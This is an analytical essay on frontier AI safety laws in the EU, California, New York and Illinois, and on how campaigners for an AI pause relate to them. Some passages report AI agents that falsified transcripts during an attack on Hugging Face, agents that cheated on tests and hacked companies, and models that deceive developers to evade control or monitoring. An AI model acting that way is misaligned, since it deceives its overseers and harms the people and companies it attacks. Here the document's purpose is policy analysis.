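European law now contains much of what inspectors would need. Developers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, officials can demand documents and source code, and AI companies' staff have a secure channel for reporting violations. A legislature that wanted PauseAI's limit could keep these rules and replace the duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP with a ban. A halt requires governments that want one and can enforce it. The Act makes it a little more likely that they could enforce a halt, but probably does much less to make them want one.

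Inspectors would still depend heavily on what companies told them. The Act's rules for general-purpose models include no register of advanced chips like the one MIRI recommended. A developer who ignored a ban would probably not notify the Commission of the resulting model.

Enforcing the law against American labs is a bigger problem. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web, but this holds only while the company wants to sell its models in Europe. A company that expected to build superintelligence soon might give up its European customers and keep training in America. The US government might also retaliate. President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, and a ban on new frontier models would cost American companies far more.

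Fournes pointed out in his speech that European governments could apply stronger pressure by refusing to export the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, using optics from the German company Zeiss. This power is separate from the AI Act. Using it would restrict the supply of new chips, but companies could still train on the ones they already own.

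## The laws that followed and whether they led further

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI within two years of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. Some campaigners had predicted that a first law would lead to stronger ones. Others expected it to provoke the industry or give legislators an excuse to move on to other issues. SB 1047 never took effect, so it provided no test of these predictions. The three later laws can begin to provide one, although New York's and Illinois's do not come into force until 1 January 2027.

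### Three laws in ten months

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He had asked a group of experts what should replace the earlier bill. One of the group's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047. The group advised the state to "trust but verify", and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

Legislators removed much of the verification before they passed the bill. Encode AI (2025), one of its sponsors, had told them in a letter of 7 August that developers would have to hire outside auditors from 2030. Amendments published a month later removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the company revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that these changes were meant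 to satisfy opponents. Three business associations still objected that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

New York's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul wanted to replace most of it with California's language. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she treated her proposal as a best offer and talks stalled until legislative leaders won back a few provisions. She signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

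Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The table compares SB 1047 with the three statutes, whose texts appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

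| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, security and shutdown capability before training; reasonable care; whistleblower protection | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk summaries with each release; report to the state on risks from internal use; whistleblower protection | Similar to California, but with a more detailed framework and no whistleblower protection; file a disclosure statement | Similar to California; file a disclosure statement |
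| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
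| Power to stop a model | No use or release at unreasonable risk; court injunctions | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds |

### What came back and what did not

The SB 1047 provisions that a halt to AI development would need most have not returned. No state now prohibits companies from using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that none of SB 1047's successors in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included its shutdown requirement. The successors also dropped the duties on owners of large computing clusters, so they would do little to help build the off-switch MIRI wants.

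Other losses were temporary. New York and Illinois restored the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. SB 1047's sponsors had given up a dedicated regulator in August 2024, but New York now has an office, paid for by the developers, that can write rules and demand further reports. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, but they do not have to decide whether its models are safe.

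New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to build or run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement creates a register rather than a licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. A future legislature could add a safety test to the filing requirement, which would bring it closer to the licensing that Bourgon wanted in 2023.

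In a few respects the new laws go further than SB 1047. They list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk, which SB 1047 never stated so directly. They require large developers to assess the danger from models they use internally and regularly send the state a summary. This should matter to someone who fears that a superintelligent model could cause a catastrophe before anyone sells it. The states can also fine a company for breaking its own framework even if nobody was hurt, whereas the final SB 1047 required harm or imminent danger.

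But the fines are small relative to revenue. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $20 million for the $200 million training run in the earlier example.

The revenue threshold creates a gap that SB 1047 did not have. A well-funded startup could spend billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence and sell nothing until it succeeded. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an auditor. All of SB 1047's requirements would have applied to the startup, because they depended on the model's cost rather than the company's revenue.

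OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow the definition of a reportable incident is. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if someone is injured or killed. Other harm counts if it comes from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents did falsify some transcripts, but the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could dispute that the deception showed such a risk. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more clearly, since it included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if this raised the risk of a critical harm.

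Fining companies for breaking their own promises also risks encouraging them to write vague commitments, which are much harder to break than precise ones. Anthropic made many of its safety goals non-binding in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons and may not have had the law in mind, but any company's lawyers would now have grounds to recommend the same change.

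### Where the campaigners stood

Public positions on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 from PauseAI US, MIRI or ControlAI are hard to find. None of the three groups is among the dozens of supporters that the Assembly committee listed for SB 53, or among the listed opponents. Their absence is weak evidence of what they thought, because a group can favour a bill without registering its support.

People close to them did take sides. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, signed Encode AI's letter. So did Buck Shlegeris and *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Stuart Russell, who later spoke at PauseAI's conference in Brussels, said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Jai Jaisimha also signed the letter, though a year earlier he had complained that amendments had turned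 SB 1047 into a lapdog. SB 53 was weaker still, but he may have decided that a weak law was better than another veto.

PauseAI's British branch seems to have written the fullest assessment from within the movement. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, says that the American laws have no "kill switches" and don't require anyone with the power to stop a release to examine the model first. It recommends that Britain first match the existing laws, then let the AI Security Institute test every model before release, with the power to delay or block it. The briefing treats the American laws as a step toward stricter ones, although it doesn't call for a pause.

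In 2025, PauseAI US campaigned against preemption, in the form of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Elmore and De Simone gave callers a sample script that cited experts who feared mass harm within a few years but mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. The script also included a request that senators object under the Byrd Rule, which keeps unrelated measures out of budget bills. One reader doubted that daily calls about parliamentary procedure would change anyone's mind.

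The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, but opposition to a ban was weaker than that vote suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, said the ban had failed because of how it was written to fit the budget rules, and that many senators would support another version.

People who think the state laws would not prevent extinction can still have good reasons to fight their removal. The ban offered no federal rules in return, so it would have removed even a small direct benefit without replacing it. For anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years, the ban was also effectively permanent. State laws also give safety campaigners bargaining power, because companies would rather follow one national law than many different state laws, and may accept a stricter federal law to get it. Campaigners lose that bargaining power if Congress overrides the state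 laws without requiring anything in return.

None of the three groups seems to have welcomed preemption on the grounds that companies could no longer defend themselves by saying they had complied with state laws. A campaigner who thinks safety rules mainly make scaling look acceptable might reason that way, but PauseAI US, at least, acted as though the laws helped its cause more than the cover they gave companies hurt it.

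### How far the first law spread

The prediction that other states would copy California was correct. The day SB 53 was signed, RAISE Act sponsors Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores said in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that California had shown safeguards were "both necessary and possible", and they called on New York to act. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois then based its law on California's and New York's.

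New York also shows how a first law can hold back a second. When its legislature passed the RAISE Act, no state had a frontier AI law, and the bill included a ban on dangerous releases. By the time Hochul decided on the bill, California had a weaker law, SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that the final version closely followed SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and the same content for safety frameworks. Hochul might have weakened or vetoed the bill anyway, but SB 53 gave her a respectable alternative and an argument for consistency between states.

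Seven months after New York's compromise, Illinois moved toward stricter rules. Its legislation kept the common definitions and added a duty that California had dropped, much as the commenter who compared AI laws to fire safety rules had expected. Only five senators voted against it. The audits it requires are still much closer to ordinary corporate compliance than to a halt in AI development.

CSIS concluded that states had tried many approaches, but that only modest ones resembling existing industry practice had become law. It attributed the similarities to shared ideas and to the same companies, researchers and advocates taking part in debates in Europe and several American states. This makes it hard to credit SB 53 with everything that followed. New York's legislators had passed their bill before Newsom signed SB 53, and some of the advocates would have gone to Illinois anyway.

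A LessWrong user wrote that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would do much on its own, and asked whether the laws were symbolic, useful in themselves or groundwork for something larger. Illinois's audits are evidence that they were groundwork, but a halt would require a much larger step.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of all three laws went much further than those laws. Gounardes, Bores and Wiener, joined by the Illinois legislators Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, called on the leading AI companies to agree immediately on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The companies would negotiate a framework that outside experts could verify, and keep to it until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

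In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Two years earlier, Wiener had called SB 1047 a light-touch measure. The lawmakers had now publicly accepted that their own laws were not enough. Soares had feared that sponsors of mild bills would never say this.

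They asked companies to agree to a slower pace, not a halt, with no legal penalty for refusing, and did not say how slow the pace should be. They added that the agreement would not replace government action, though they thought governments were unlikely to move fast enough.

The timing suggests that the summer's incidents prompted the statement. The lawmakers called the incidents "a warning shot" and mentioned agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, also cites GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had said two days earlier was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks. People who had not sponsored state AI laws were making similar requests, including the AI company employees who had written to the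 US government that summer.

The laws probably influenced who spoke and how much attention they got. The five lawmakers had passed the country's three strongest AI safety laws, so they could present themselves as a group with experience of the subject. They had also spent months or years learning about AI and negotiating with the companies they were now addressing. But legislators who already worry about AI are more likely to write AI laws, so the same five might have signed such a statement even if all their bills had failed.

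A better test would compare them with legislators who sponsored similar bills that did not pass. If those legislators were just as willing to call for pacing after the summer, passing a law made little difference. The statement doesn't allow this comparison, because it came only from people whose bills had passed.

It does count against the simplest version of crowding out, in which a legislator passes an AI law and considers the problem solved. These five asked for more within a year of SB 53 and within two months of SB 315. But Eleveld and Jaisimha were worried about whole legislatures, and most members had done much less work on AI than the sponsors. Whether those other members will vote for a stronger law may become clear in the sessions that begin in 2027.

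The federal government's behaviour also suggests that events matter more than earlier laws. The Trump administration opposed state AI laws. Yet after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, an economic adviser to the president said the administration was studying an order that would allow the release of powerful models only after they had been "proven safe". CSIS reports that the order issued in June made this process voluntary. That same month the government used export control powers, which were unrelated to SB 1047 and its successors, to bar people who were not US citizens from two of Anthropic's models.

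### Backlash

AI News' *California's new AI safety law* (2025) reported that industry opponents, including Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, copies the methods of a committee that ran negative advertisements for the cryptocurrency industry. Tech Oversight (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies and so is not neutral, wrote that Leading the Future's explicit goal was to attack Democrats who pursue AI safety legislation.

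The spending did not stop New York or Illinois from passing their laws, though it may have made legislators and governors more cautious. The spending is bad news for any campaigner who hoped modest demands would avoid a fight. If rules that mostly require what companies already do can attract this much opposition, a halt to AI development would attract far more. But if companies will fight any rule, campaigners have less reason to ask for a weak one.

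The industry was divided over SB 53. Anthropic supported the bill, telling legislators that it would formalise what the company and its main competitors were already doing, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Someone who fears that safety rules make scaling respectable could cite this as a clear example, since a leading developer endorsed a law on the grounds that it already complied.

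Efforts to preempt state AI laws have been more persistent than the spending. After the Senate defeated the ten-year ban, Cruz introduced a bill letting AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. In November 2025 Representative Matsui's office (2025) published a letter opposing an attempt to add a new ban on state laws to the annual defence bill. The following month President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws and replace them with a light national framework. Wiener said in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the idea was like "a Night of the Living Dead" because "it keeps coming back".

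The frontier safety laws do not account for all of this. No state had enacted one when the House committee approved the ten-year ban in May 2025. SB 1047 might have alarmed the industry, but states had also introduced hundreds of other AI bills on matters such as discrimination and deepfakes.

The campaign against preemption also brought new allies together. AI News credits Encode AI with leading a coalition of more than 200 organisations against the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws. In June 2026, 203 legislators from both parties asked Congress to reject another attempt, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, from Senator Mike Moore's office. The legislators were defending states' right to regulate AI, and many would probably oppose a halt to AI development.

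### From first step to ceiling

A federal law modelled on SB 53 could fulfil the stepping-stone prediction but also block stronger state laws. It would extend SB 53's duties to the whole country, which supporters of state laws often say they want. If it also barred states from going further, Illinois could lose its audit requirement, and no state could revive SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

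Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group known as ARI, called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. ARI identified four gaps:

- **Verification:** nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so officials depend on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion.
- **Standards:** a company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks, and could drop a promise by publishing a new version.
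- **Updating:** California can amend its law almost every year, but Congress may take many years to change a federal one.
- **Emergencies:** a company that discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, and officials have no special power to respond.

The last gap matters most to anyone who wants a halt. A federal agency that could act quickly against one dangerous model would have some of the staff, information and legal authority needed to act against many. ARI did not ask for a halt, but closing this gap would make a halt easier to enforce.

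The Great American AI Act, which the 203 legislators opposed, would fill part of the first gap. It combines preemption with transparency rules like California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), it would also authorise the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up a system of outside auditors, who would regularly evaluate whether companies' safeguards were adequate. That is a more demanding test than the one Illinois will apply, which is whether a company has followed its own framework.

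The two hypothetical campaigners from earlier would disagree about such a trade. Suppose the federal law cut the risk twice as much as the state laws, by one percentage point instead of half a point on the pessimist's estimates and by eight points instead of four on the moderate's. The moderate should accept the trade even if it ruled out a halt. The pessimist should refuse if it would cut the chance of a halt from 10 per cent to below about 9.5, for example because Congress would think it had already dealt with AI. The groups that united against a ban with no federal rules may therefore split over a useful federal law.

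### Evidence from other fields

Behavioural researchers have tested crowding out more directly with climate policy. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, a 2019 paper by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments. The researchers asked some people whether they would support a carbon tax, and offered others a mild alternative as well, a "nudge" that would enrol households in renewable energy plans unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower when the nudge was available, including in an experiment with people involved in policymaking.

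The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying much. When they explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax and remained popular.

Like the nudge, a safety framework is attractive because it costs little and sounds relevant, while a halt would be expensive. The experiments therefore give some support to the fear that mild laws weaken demand for strong ones. They also suggest that admitting a mild measure does too little can reduce this effect. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and the sponsors' statement of September 2026 made a similar admission at greater length. If the finding applies to AI laws, these admissions should limit the loss of support for a stronger law.

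But the participants compared the nudge and the carbon tax in a single sitting. In the stepping-stone argument, a partial law helps because people live under it for several years, see it fail and then vote on a stronger one. The participants would also have paid a carbon tax themselves, while the cost of halting AI would fall first on a few companies and their investors.

Researchers have also studied whether radicals help moderates. In 2022 the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied the description of another group in the same movement. When the other group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with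 them more and supported them more. When the other group had a radical agenda but used ordinary tactics, it did not have this effect.

On these results, MIRI's demand for a global prohibition would do little for the groups behind SB 53, because it is a radical agenda rather than a radical tactic. Many people assume instead that demanding a ban makes a modest law look reasonable. Stop AI's blockades are a tactic and might do more, though they are much milder than property destruction. They could make PauseAI's lawful protests look moderate if the public can tell the two groups apart. That may be difficult, since Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI and the names are similar.

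Supporting a moderate group is also different from supporting its policy, and legislators may respond differently from online participants. Some of SB 1047's opponents seem to have seen it as the first step towards a shutdown, so the radical demand may have made the moderate bill look more extreme. SB 53 did benefit from a kind of contrast, because its supporters could point to SB 1047 as the stricter alternative. It passed the state Senate 37 to 0, compared with 32 to 1 for SB 1047. But SB 53 also required much less, which is enough to explain the difference.

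Simpson and his colleagues did not test the opposite effect, in which a successful moderate law makes people more willing to listen to radicals. Campaigners for a halt need to know whether this happens. Researchers could adapt the study's design by telling half the participants that their state had just passed a law like SB 315, then asking everyone how they felt about PauseAI and a halt.
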